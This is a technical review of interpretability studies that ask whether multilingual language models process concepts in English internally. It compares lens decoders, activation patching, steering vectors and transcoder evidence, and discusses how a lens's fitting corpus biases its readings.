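The two lenses may give different top tokens in the same language, such as "London" and "city", or one may give a word and the other a meaningless fragment. He and colleagues therefore checked which script was most common among each lens's top tokens across the layers. On 39 of the 80 Qwen prompts, the most common script was Latin for the English-fitted lens and Chinese for the Chinese-fitted one.

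Two sets of control prompts, one with digits and the other with proper nouns, had answers that are the same token in both languages. These showed no split between Latin and Chinese script. This is reassuring because a lens that produced tokens in its corpus's script regardless of the model's state would have shown a split. The fitting corpus seems to decide the language only where the model's vocabulary has separate tokens for the two languages.

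On those 39 prompts, each lens is biased towards the language of the corpus it was fitted on. If both lenses were biased towards the language of the model's answer, they would produce the same script on each prompt, since the answer doesn't depend on the lens. On the London prompt, the English-fitted lens gave an English word although the prompt and the expected answer were both Chinese. Wendler and colleagues feared the opposite, that the tuned lens would be biased towards the output language.

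The count is also limited because it covers just under half of the prompts, with no breakdown of the rest. The split was less frequent with 300 texts, though He and colleagues don't say by how much, and the top tokens differed as often as before. A Jacobian lens is usually fitted on about 1,000 texts. If the split kept becoming rarer as texts were added, two lenses fitted on that many might still produce different words, but rarely in different languages.

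Near the end of the network, the ridge translators' disagreement falls from 78% at layer 26 to 24% at layer 29, while the Jacobian lenses' rises from 51% to 62%. This is probably because a ridge translator is normally fitted to predict the final-layer state, while the Jacobian lens has no such target. Once the answer and its language can be read from an intermediate state, two ridge translators should converge on the model's output, whatever text they were fitted on. If this explanation is right, a ridge translator leans towards its corpus's language in earlier layers and the output language in later ones. Counting the writing systems in the ridge translators' outputs would test this, but the published count doesn't include them.

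### Why derivatives depend on the language of the text

When a tuned lens can't decode the language of the answer from the state, it outputs the average prediction for its fitting corpus. The Jacobian lens isn't trained to predict anything, so its dependence on the corpus needs another explanation.

The English-fitted and Chinese-fitted lenses differ, so the layers after layer 26 must respond differently to the same small change in the hidden state in English and Chinese text. If those layers applied the same linear map in every context, the derivatives would be the same for every text and the two lenses would be identical. One plausible account is that the hidden state represents London in a form that several languages share, and the later layers produce the word in the language of the surrounding text. Strengthening this representation would make "London" more likely in an English article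 and "伦敦" more likely in a Chinese one. Averaging the derivatives over English articles would then link the representation to the English word.

This would be consistent with Wendler and colleagues' concept space, but the experiment doesn't establish that such a space exists, because the two languages could also use separate representations that respond differently for some other reason.

On this account, both lenses are working correctly. A Jacobian lens is defined to show what a state tends to make the model output in texts like those in the fitting corpus. "London" is a reasonable result for a lens fitted on English texts, and "伦敦" for one fitted on Chinese texts. It would be a mistake to infer from either word which language the model was working in on this prompt.

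### Different words with a shared feature

If the lenses differ only in which word they give for the same concept, a researcher could still trust a lens to show which concept the model represents, such as London. He et al. test whether the lenses differ only in this way, using Sparse Readout Prism, a method that explains a token's score by features that many tokens share.

The method works on the unembedding matrix. It trains a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to rebuild vectors from a small selection of learned directions, on the matrix's rows. Each token's vector $u_t$ becomes

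$$u_t = \mu + \sum_i z_{t,i}\,d_i + r_t$$

where $\mu$ is the average row, $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, $z_{t,i}$ is the amount of that feature in token $t$, and $r_t$ is what the autoencoder fails to rebuild. A token uses at most 128 features in the main Qwen dictionary and 256 in the Ministral one. Because a logit is a dot product, it splits in the same way. If $\tilde h$ is the state that a lens passes to the unembedding matrix, then

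$$\tilde h \cdot u_t = \tilde h \cdot \mu + \sum_i z_{t,i}\,(\tilde h \cdot d_i) + \tilde h \cdot r_t$$

Each term in the sum is one feature's contribution to the score. The vectors for "London" and "伦敦" differ but can share some features. On the London prompt, the same feature makes the largest contribution to the score for "London" under the English-fitted lens and for "伦敦" under the Chinese-fitted one.

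At layer 26 of Qwen, the two lenses had different top tokens on 51% of prompts but the same dominant feature on 75%. (The dominant feature is the one with the largest contribution, positive or negative, to the lens's own top token.) The lenses would naturally share a feature when they chose the same token, but they chose the same token on only 49% of prompts. They must therefore also have shared a dominant feature on at least half of the prompts where their tokens differed.

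Agreement is much lower at layer 21. The top tokens differed on 80% of prompts and the dominant feature matched on only 26%, so the dominant feature could have matched in at most a third of the disagreements. Across all four layers, it matched in 44% of disagreements on Qwen and 60–61% on Ministral. The fitting corpus appears to affect more than just the language of the word, especially in the earlier layers.

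A shared feature could also be trivial, such as one that supports all common tokens. To guard against this, He and colleagues compared the whole pattern of contributions using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical patterns and about 0 for unrelated ones. English-fitted and Chinese-fitted lenses scored about 0.70 on both models, and above 0.50 even without the dominant features. Pairs of different concepts from the same kind of task scored below 0.10, so the overlap depends on the concept. But two Ministral lenses fitted on the same language scored 0.98–0.99, so the corpus changes the contributions as well as the top word.

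Sparse Readout Prism starts from the state that a lens has already transformed, so it describes the lens's output without correcting it. It learns its features separately from the lenses, but it chooses training rows partly by how often their tokens rank high on English passages from WikiText-2. The autoencoder may therefore represent English words more accurately than Chinese ones. The individual features also depend on how the autoencoder is trained. In a test on a smaller Qwen model, a feature from one training run often corresponded to several features in another, so the percentages for matching features are specific to each dictionary.

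### Fitting on several languages at once

Fitting a lens on both English and Chinese might avoid the problem, but no published study seems to have varied the mix of languages while holding the model, decoder and hidden states fixed. He and colleagues fitted every lens on a single language, and the evidence on mixed corpora comes from studies designed for other purposes.

Bayazit and colleagues fitted their tuned lens on the most balanced corpus, in which each of the 27 languages supplied only about 4% of the texts. That lens moved away from English, whereas the Jacobian lens fitted on English alone gave English on a Chinese prompt. The two findings are compatible because a tuned lens can learn which states lead to which language from a mixed corpus, but not from an English one.

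That reading is only plausible, because the studies used different decoders and mostly different models. Bayazit and colleagues list the fitting corpus among the choices that could shift their numbers, but expect the qualitative trends to hold. He and colleagues' results make this doubtful for a change from 27 languages to one. Bayazit and colleagues found that changing the subject of the questions, or the set of candidate languages, had only modest effects, but those changes affect the test prompts and the scoring, not the text used to fit the tuned lens.

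Their result also cannot separate the effect of the prompt's language from that of the output's, since a question in Turkish normally leads to a continuation in Turkish. The London prompt has the same limitation. If the model translated from French into Chinese and the lens were fitted on German, the prompt, output and corpus would each be in a different language.

*Indic-TunedLens* comes closer to a direct comparison, since it applies two tuned lenses to the same model and question, although the standard lens's training corpus is unknown. He and colleagues' results show that changing the corpus alone can change the language of the decoded tokens, which makes it more credible that the English tokens on the Hindi prompt came from the standard lens. But the same results weaken *Indic-TunedLens*'s further inference that the Hindi tokens reveal what the model represents, because training a lens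 on an Indian-language corpus can also favour Hindi words.

For the Jacobian lens, the missing experiment would be cheap. The lens is an average over texts, so a lens for a mixed corpus is a weighted average of the two that He and colleagues already have. If $\pi$ is the share of English texts, then

$$J_{\text{mix}} = \pi\,J_{\text{EN}} + (1-\pi)\,J_{\text{ZH}}$$

No new derivatives are needed. Varying $\pi$ could even help to separate the state's own lean from the effect of the corpus. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the English-fitted lens raises the score of "London" by 3 relative to "伦敦", and the Chinese-fitted lens lowers it by 3. Suppose also that the state's own lean adds an amount $s$ under both lenses, positive for English and negative for Chinese. Ignoring normalisation, the difference between the scores is

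$$z_{\text{London}} - z_{\text{伦敦}} = 3\pi - 3(1-\pi) + s = 6\pi - 3 + s$$

With only these two words in the vocabulary, "London" gets the following probabilities:

| State | English texts only | Half English, half Chinese | Chinese texts only |
|---|---|---|---|
| leans towards English ($s = 1$) | 0.98 | 0.73 | 0.12 |
| leans towards Chinese ($s = -1$) | 0.88 | 0.27 | 0.02 |

Each single-language lens decodes both states into the same language, and only the mixed lens distinguishes them. The two words tie when English makes up a third of the corpus for the first state and two thirds for the second, so the English share at which they tie measures how far each state leans toward English.

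In a real model, using equal numbers of texts in each language wouldn't guarantee a neutral lens. For example, the derivatives might be larger in English text, which would give English more influence than its share of the texts suggests. Comparing tying points between prompts or layers would be safer than treating 50% as neutral. Even then, the result would describe a lean towards certain words under this family of lenses, but wouldn't show whether the model relies on that lean.

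### Chinese words from an English-fitted lens

The language of the fitting corpus doesn't always determine the language of a lens's output. *Towards surfacing model algorithms with meta-tokens*, a post on the Alignment Forum, describes a Jacobian lens for Qwen3.6-27B that was fitted on 25 sequences of 128 tokens, mainly from the Pile, which is mostly English. On English prompts, this lens often gave Chinese tokens. When the model read an ambiguous line of verse about a drummer boy, "什么意思" ("what does this mean") appeared at the line break, shortly before tokens such as "poem" and "song". When a question had several possible answers, "大概率" ("most likely") tended to appear before the model hedged.

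In these cases the prompt and reply are in English and the corpus is mostly English, so a simple rule based on the corpus or the output language would not predict Chinese readings. The post suggests that vocabulary is responsible. The Jacobian lens can show only single tokens, and Qwen has single Chinese tokens for some ideas that take several tokens in English. "What does this mean" has no single English token, so the nearest available label may be Chinese. The researchers were looking for unusual tokens of this kind, so their examples don't show how common Chinese readings are. Still, the tokens don't look random, because steering the model away from the "what does this mean" directions made it miss puns and rhymes more often, while steering along random directions had little effect.

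The plain logit lens, which has no fitting corpus, can also give Chinese on English text. He and colleagues applied it to the opening of Dickens's *A Tale of Two Cities* in the smaller Qwen3.5-2B. At the second "it" in "It was the best of times, it was", the top token at layer 18 was "最差", Chinese for "worst", which appears shortly afterward in the text. On Ministral, the logit lens gave the English "worst" in the same passage. Many other tokens in the Qwen display are nonsense, so a single apt word isn't strong evidence, but a fitting corpus can't have produced it. The unembedding matrix and the hidden states evidently contribute a language bias of their own, which differs between models.

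One practical response is to count words for a concept in every language likely to appear. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) does this for falsity. Its Jacobian lens for Qwen3-8B, fitted on 24 generic chain-of-thought texts, gives both English and Chinese words. The paper therefore counts how many of the top ten tokens belong to a list of 15 English and 35 Chinese words such as "false", "wrong" and "mistake", along with their variants. This count should change less when a refitted lens replaces an English word with its Chinese equivalent. It can't help determine which language the model works in internally, because it deliberately treats English and Chinese words alike.

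### Which English readings this undermines

The result most directly affects English readings from learned decoders that were fitted on mostly English text or on an unknown corpus. These decoders include Nie and colleagues' tuned lens for Llama-3-8B.

This problem affects the original finding by Wendler and colleagues less. They used the logit lens, which has nothing to fit, so the choice of fitting corpus can't explain why "flower" appears in the intermediate layers before the model outputs "花". The separate concern about the English-trained unembedding matrix remains.

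It is uncertain how far this result extends to the tuned lens. Of the decoders that He and colleagues tested, ridge translators are the most similar to it, but a standard tuned lens has a different objective and is trained on far more text. More English text would reduce noise but still provide little information about states that precede Chinese words, so a similar dependence on the training language seems likely. Measuring it would require training tuned lenses on English, Chinese and mixed text for the same model.

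The experiment also covers only two models and one position per prompt, the last, where the model has to produce a word. Fitting the lens on another language may matter more or less in the middle of a sentence. Comparing top tokens is also a crude measure, because a tiny change in scores can reverse the order of two nearly tied words, and the disagreement rates count this the same as a complete change of subject.

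More text and more models would make these figures more reliable, but they wouldn't show which lens is correct. A lens fitted on the language of the prompt should reflect how the later layers behave on similar text, but it is also likely to favour the output language, which could hide an English intermediate step. Fitting on English has the opposite risk of showing an English step that isn't there. Agreement with the model's final answer can't settle the choice, because the question is whether the middle layers differ from that answer. He and colleagues don't claim that either of their lenses is correct, and they leave causal tests with activation patching to future work.

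## Evidence from interventions and language-shared features

All the lens readings so far pass through the unembedding matrix, which represents words of particular languages, and the learned decoders are also influenced by the corpus they were fitted on. Interventions avoid both problems because they don't require decoding the middle layers into words. A researcher changes a hidden state, lets the model's own later layers process it, and looks at what the model writes.

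### Copying a hidden state into another prompt

Activation patching uses two runs of the same model, one on a source prompt $S$ and one on a target prompt $T$. The researcher copies the hidden state at one position after layer $j$ of the source run into the target run, and lets the target run continue from there:

$$h_{i}^{(j)}(T) \leftarrow h_{i'}^{(j)}(S)$$

If the output then reflects the source prompt, the copied state contained the relevant information in a form that the later layers can use.

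In *Separating Tongue from Thought*, Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024) applied this to Llama-2-7B with word-translation prompts like the one for "fleur". In their main example, the source prompt asks for a translation of the German word for "book" into Italian, and the target prompt asks for a translation of the French word for "lemon" into Chinese. Without patching, the model completes the target prompt with "柠檬", the Chinese word for lemon. They copied the state at the final quotation mark, one layer at a time, for 200 pairs of prompts.

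| Layer copied | Typical output | Taken from the source prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 0–11 | "柠檬" (lemon, in Chinese) | nothing |
| 12–16 | "limone" (lemon, in Italian) | the language |
| 17–31 | "libro" (book, in Italian) | the language and the concept |

Up to layer 11, the state at the quotation mark contains nothing specific to the translation. From layer 12, it determines the language of the answer, but the later layers still take the concept from the word "citron" earlier in the prompt. From about layer 17, the copied state also supplies the concept.

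The order isn't universal. The stage that combined the new language with the old concept was less pronounced in Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen1.5. Dumas and colleagues also note that a parallel study of factual recall by Fierro and colleagues found the opposite order.

For Llama-2-7B, though, the result supports an assumption behind Wendler and colleagues' objection to the tuned lens, that the middle-layer state already encodes the language of the answer. The logit lens starts to show English around the middle of the network, and by then patching the state at the quotation mark can already switch the output to another language. So a state that decodes to "flower" probably also encodes that the answer should be in Chinese. Patching doesn't show that an affine translator could extract this information, because the later layers that use it are not linear.

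### Averaging a concept over five languages

Dumas and colleagues then tested whether the concept is tied to the language of the word that expresses it. They took prompts that translate the same word from German, Dutch, Chinese, Spanish and Russian into various languages, and averaged the hidden states at the end of that word. In a French-to-Chinese prompt, they replaced the French word's hidden state with this average at a given layer and all later ones. If each state were tied to its own language, the average would mix five language-specific states and the translation should get worse.

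The model gave the correct Chinese word a higher probability when the state was averaged over several language pairs than when it came from a single pair. Averaging over five sets of examples for one language pair brought no such gain, so the improvement must come from the variety of languages. The same improvement appeared in Llama-2-70B, Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B, Qwen1.5 7B and Aya-23-8B. In another experiment, the model could also write a good definition of a concept from its averaged state.

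None of the translation prompts contained English, so the result may look like evidence against an English intermediate step. It isn't. Suppose that the state for each language $i$ is the sum of a shared meaning $m$, the English form of the word $e$, and something peculiar to that language, $l_i$. Then

$$\frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5} h_i = m + e + \frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5} l_i$$

Averaging across languages weakens the parts that differ between them but preserves both the meaning and the English form. A model that first translates every word into English would therefore pass this test, as would one whose concepts belong to no language.

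The experiment is therefore relevant to the strongest of the three claims, that the later layers use the English form of the answer, but doesn't settle it. The later layers can use something that several languages share, which could be English. This is compatible with both the English words from the logit lens and the target-language words from Bayazit and colleagues' tuned lens.

The result for Qwen1.5 weakly suggests that a model can share concepts between languages without decoding to English in its middle layers. This inference depends on Zhang and colleagues' brief report that they found no English in the middle layers of that model family.

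### Does English come before the content?

Qian and Scherrer (2026), in *Language Defaults Before Content*, argue that English does have a special role in the computation. They studied how the base version of Gemma-3-4B, a 34-layer Google model, translates whole sentences. Each prompt contained five translated examples and a sentence to translate, and ended with the name of the target language and a colon. They looked for sentences that the model translated well in one direction and badly in another, and copied the state at the final colon from the successful run into the failing one. They applied this patch only while the model produced its first token.

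A state patched in from a successful run might supply the content of the sentence or just the language of the answer. To distinguish the two, Qian and Scherrer repeated the patch with a state from a different sentence and with the average state of all successful runs. If these patches work as well as the original, the content can't be responsible.

In six of the comparisons, the successful run translates a non-English sentence into English, and the failing run translates into Chinese, Russian or Norwegian Nynorsk. Copying a state from before layer 15 has almost no effect. Copying one at layer 15 or 16 switches the output to English, with 68% to 94% of outputs ending up in English, depending on the comparison. A state from a different sentence works as well as one from the same sentence.

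The content of a copied state begins to affect accuracy at layer 17. On a multiple-choice reading test, copying a state from a run that had correctly answered the same question in another language gave 22% accuracy at layer 16 and 71% at layer 17. With states from other questions, accuracy stayed near the chance level of 25%.

Most other target languages become transferable much later, usually at layers 22 to 24, and less reliably. The patch turned at most 44% of Khmer outputs into Chinese, 12% of Nynorsk outputs into Swedish and 8% of Ukrainian outputs into Russian. Two other models showed the same order:

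| Layer at which patching first transfers | Gemma-3-4B (34 layers) | Qwen3.5-9B (32 layers) | Llama-3.1-8B (32 layers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| English as output language | 16 | 18 | 13 |
| Content | 17 | 19 | 14 |
| A closely related output language, such as Swedish instead of Nynorsk | 24 | 28 | 24 |

Qian and Scherrer conclude that the models first default to English, then add the content, and only later select the target language.

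The patching results don't fully support the first step of that conclusion, because every copied state behind the English result came from a prompt that asked for English. The switch shows that a request for English can take effect from layer 15 or 16, but not that a state leading to a Chinese answer is English at that depth. The argument for an English default depends on the fact that languages such as Chinese and Hindi transfer later.

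That contrast may have another cause. The patch replaces the state at only one position, so later layers can still attend to the name of the original target language and five examples written in it. A patched-in request for English may withstand their influence better than one for Hindi. Qian and Scherrer warn that a failed patch doesn't show that information is absent from the model, since other positions may carry it.

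The early switch also occurs with other widely used languages in Latin script. They group these languages with English as "an English and high-resource Latin default". This would explain why Italian already transferred at layer 12 in Dumas and colleagues' experiment.

### The match with the logit lens

Qian and Scherrer also applied the logit lens at the final colon. For translation from English into Nynorsk, they summed the probabilities of function words (grammatical words such as "the") that exist only in English. The total was 0.012 at layer 16, peaked at 0.47 at layer 22 and fell to 0.03 by layer 33. For translation from English into Russian, the total probability of Cyrillic tokens stayed between 0.05 and 0.10 up to layer 23, then reached 0.38 at layer 24 and 0.97 at layer 33. The probability of Chinese characters also rose at layer 24 when the target was Chinese.

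The depths agree well with the patching results, but the English words are weaker evidence than they look. All these lens figures come from prompts with an English source sentence, so the English could be left over from that sentence. The patching comparisons that produced the switch to English avoid this problem, so patching and the lens give similar timing on different sets of prompts.

The study supports the logit lens on when the target language emerges, but doesn't compare the lens with a learned decoder. It comes close to the strongest of the three claims because it changes what the later layers receive. However, the change concerns the language of the whole answer, so the study can't show that the model needs the English word "flower" to write "花".

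### Steering with English vectors

Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025), in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, studied four larger models writing freely in French, German, Dutch and Mandarin. Part of their evidence comes from the logit lens. When Llama-3.1-70B continued a French sentence about a boat, its middle layers decoded to English for "eau" (water), "lac" (lake) and "soleil" (sun), but not for "du" and "le".

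Each model generated 720 sentences, and GPT-4o checked whether a close English equivalent of each word appeared among the decoded tokens. In Mandarin, one appeared for 71% of words in Gemma-2-27B, 69% in Mixtral-8x22B, 55% in Llama-3.1-70B and 41% in Aya-23-35B, the model trained on the widest range of languages. English equivalents often appeared for nouns and verbs but, at least in Llama and Aya, rarely for prepositions, determiners and conjunctions.

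This does not necessarily conflict with the English function words in Gemma-3-4B, because Qian and Scherrer looked only at the start of a translation, where "the" is a natural first word in English, and they used a different model. Both results depend on the logit lens, so they support only the claim that English words can be decoded.

The steering experiments don't depend on any readout. To steer a model, Schut and colleagues add a fixed vector $v$ to its hidden states while it writes:

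$$h \leftarrow h + \gamma\, v, \qquad v = \bar h_{\text{topic}} - \bar h_{\text{contrast}}$$

Here $\bar h_{\text{topic}}$ is the average state over sentences that contain a given word, such as "animal", $\bar h_{\text{contrast}}$ is the average over sentences without it, and $\gamma$ sets the strength. A second vector pushes the model towards the desired output language. The steering counts as successful if the model's sentence contains the intended word and isn't stuttering or nonsense. Each topic has a separate vector for each language, built from sentences in that language. The vectors built from English sentences generally worked best, even better than those built from sentences in the language the model was writing.

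Schut and colleagues argue that if the concept space were truly universal, vectors from all languages would work about equally well. This is evidence for the second claim, that hidden states lie nearer to English than to other languages, and it agrees with the logit lens results without relying on that method.

But a vector built from English sentences does not necessarily encode English. It is the difference between two sets of English sentences, so whatever they share, including the language, cancels out, as in the swap of "big" and "long". This leaves the topic as the model represents it when reading English. That version may work better because the model has read much more English and represents its words more precisely. English words are also easier to process because they take fewer tokens. In Llama-3.1-70B, the English words in the dataset average 1.39 tokens, compared with 2.03 to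 2.12 for the French, Dutch and German ones. A vector built from Dutch sentences could point in the same language-neutral direction with more noise.

Vectors for the same topic in different languages share most of their direction, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, and this fits the explanation. Researchers could test it by averaging the Dutch, French, German and Mandarin vectors for a topic and comparing the result with the English vector. If the average steered as well, the English vector's advantage would come from precision. Dumas and colleagues' averages suggest that an average could steer this well.

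Schut and colleagues also mixed the hidden states of two prompts that ask for the same fact in different languages, such as the capital of Canada in Dutch and in English:

$$h = \alpha\, h_{\text{Dutch}} + (1-\alpha)\, h_{\text{English}}$$

As $\alpha$ varied, the language of the answer changed, while accuracy generally stayed between the accuracies for the two original prompts. The fact and the language therefore seem at least partly separable. All four models tended most strongly to answer in English, which fits Qian and Scherrer's default. However, this tendency in the output doesn't show that the models retrieved the fact in English.

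### A model trained without English

Training a model without English is a direct way to test whether shared concepts require it. In *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2026) trained several GPT-2-style models with 12 layers and about 178 million parameters. They trained four on English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese, with English making up between 20% and 90% of the data, and another only on French, German, Arabic and Chinese, in equal parts.

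To compare the models, Harrasse and colleagues trained cross-layer transcoders. A transcoder is a second network that learns to imitate the feed-forward part of each layer, using features of which only a few are active at a time. In a cross-layer transcoder, a feature found in one layer can contribute to the output of that layer and all later ones. For each feature $f$, they counted the text sequences in each language that activate it and turned the counts into shares $p_l$. The multilingual score is the entropy of these shares, scaled to lie between 0 and 1:

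$$H(f) = -\frac{1}{\ln L}\sum_{l=1}^{L} p_l \ln p_l$$

With $L = 5$ languages, a feature active only in French scores 0, one equally active in French and German scores 0.43, and one equally active in all five scores 1. The method does not use the unembedding matrix.

In all the mixtures with English, the average score was low in the early layers, rose in the middle and fell towards the output. The model trained without English had the same curve, peaking in layers 5 and 6, so English evidently isn't needed for middle layers that several languages share. Smaller four-layer models didn't show this curve, so some depth may be necessary.

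This is evidence against the idea that a multilingual model has to translate into English internally. It is much weaker evidence about a model like Llama-2, which learned mostly from English. The score measures how many languages activate a feature, and a feature that is active in five languages can still lie closest to the English word, so the curves could look alike even if one model leaned strongly towards English. There are signs of such a lean, since the features of other languages overlapped with English ones by 77% to 84%, and the overlap grew with the English share of the training text.

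A transcoder, like a learned lens, is fitted on a corpus. Harrasse and colleagues sampled every language equally because an English-heavy corpus could have biased the features towards English. Their results come mainly from models far smaller than those in the lens studies, although they found a similar curve in Llama-3.2-1B.

Harrasse and colleagues also intervened on the late layers, where a few features are active on 50% to 100% of the tokens of one language. When they switched off one language's features and added another's, the word in the new language rose substantially in the model's ranking, but making it the top prediction usually took further changes. So the late layers convert shared content into a particular language, as Wendler and colleagues proposed in their account of the concept space.

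English had fewer of these high-frequency features than other languages. Harrasse and colleagues suggest that English may be a default that needs fewer explicit signals. This could also explain why a request for English transfers so early in Qian and Scherrer's experiments. Shared middle layers are compatible with both the English words from the logit lens and the target-language words from tuned lenses, so the transcoder results don't support one over the other.

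### Why two decoders can disagree about a shared concept

Suppose a middle-layer state contains a concept shared between languages and, separately, the language of the answer. The logit lens gives "flower" if the English word's output vector is the nearest, while a tuned lens fitted on several languages can combine the two parts into "花". The Jacobian lens gives whichever word the concept tends to produce in the texts used to fit the lens, for example "London" or "伦敦". All three readings can correctly describe the same state, because each decoder relates the concept to words differently.

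Dumas and colleagues' patching results and Wendler and colleagues' logit-lens curves together suggest a prediction for what a tuned lens would decode from Llama-2-7B on translation prompts. The prediction assumes that the lens was trained on enough text in the target language and that an affine map can extract the information that patching transfers. No one appears to have tested this prediction.

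| Layers | What patching transfers | Logit lens | Tuned lens fitted on several languages (predicted) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–11 | neither language nor concept | neither word | the average for its fitting corpus |
| 12–16 | the language of the answer | little, until English starts to rise | common words in the target language |
| 17–26 | language and concept | mostly the English word | the answer in the target language |
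| 27–31 | language and concept | the target-language word rises steeply | the answer in the target language |

Refitting a tuned lens on a different mix of languages may change its readings more in Gemma-3-4B than in Llama-2-7B. If the late transfer that Qian and Scherrer found in Gemma means that the state at the final colon doesn't specify a language such as Chinese before about layer 24, a tuned lens couldn't recover the language from that state. Its readings in layers 17 to 23 should then depend on the corpus it was fitted on. In layers 17 to 26 of Llama-2-7B, the corpus should matter much less, because the lens can recover the language of the answer from the state. Fitting tuned lenses for both models on the same two corpora, one mostly English and one balanced, would test this.
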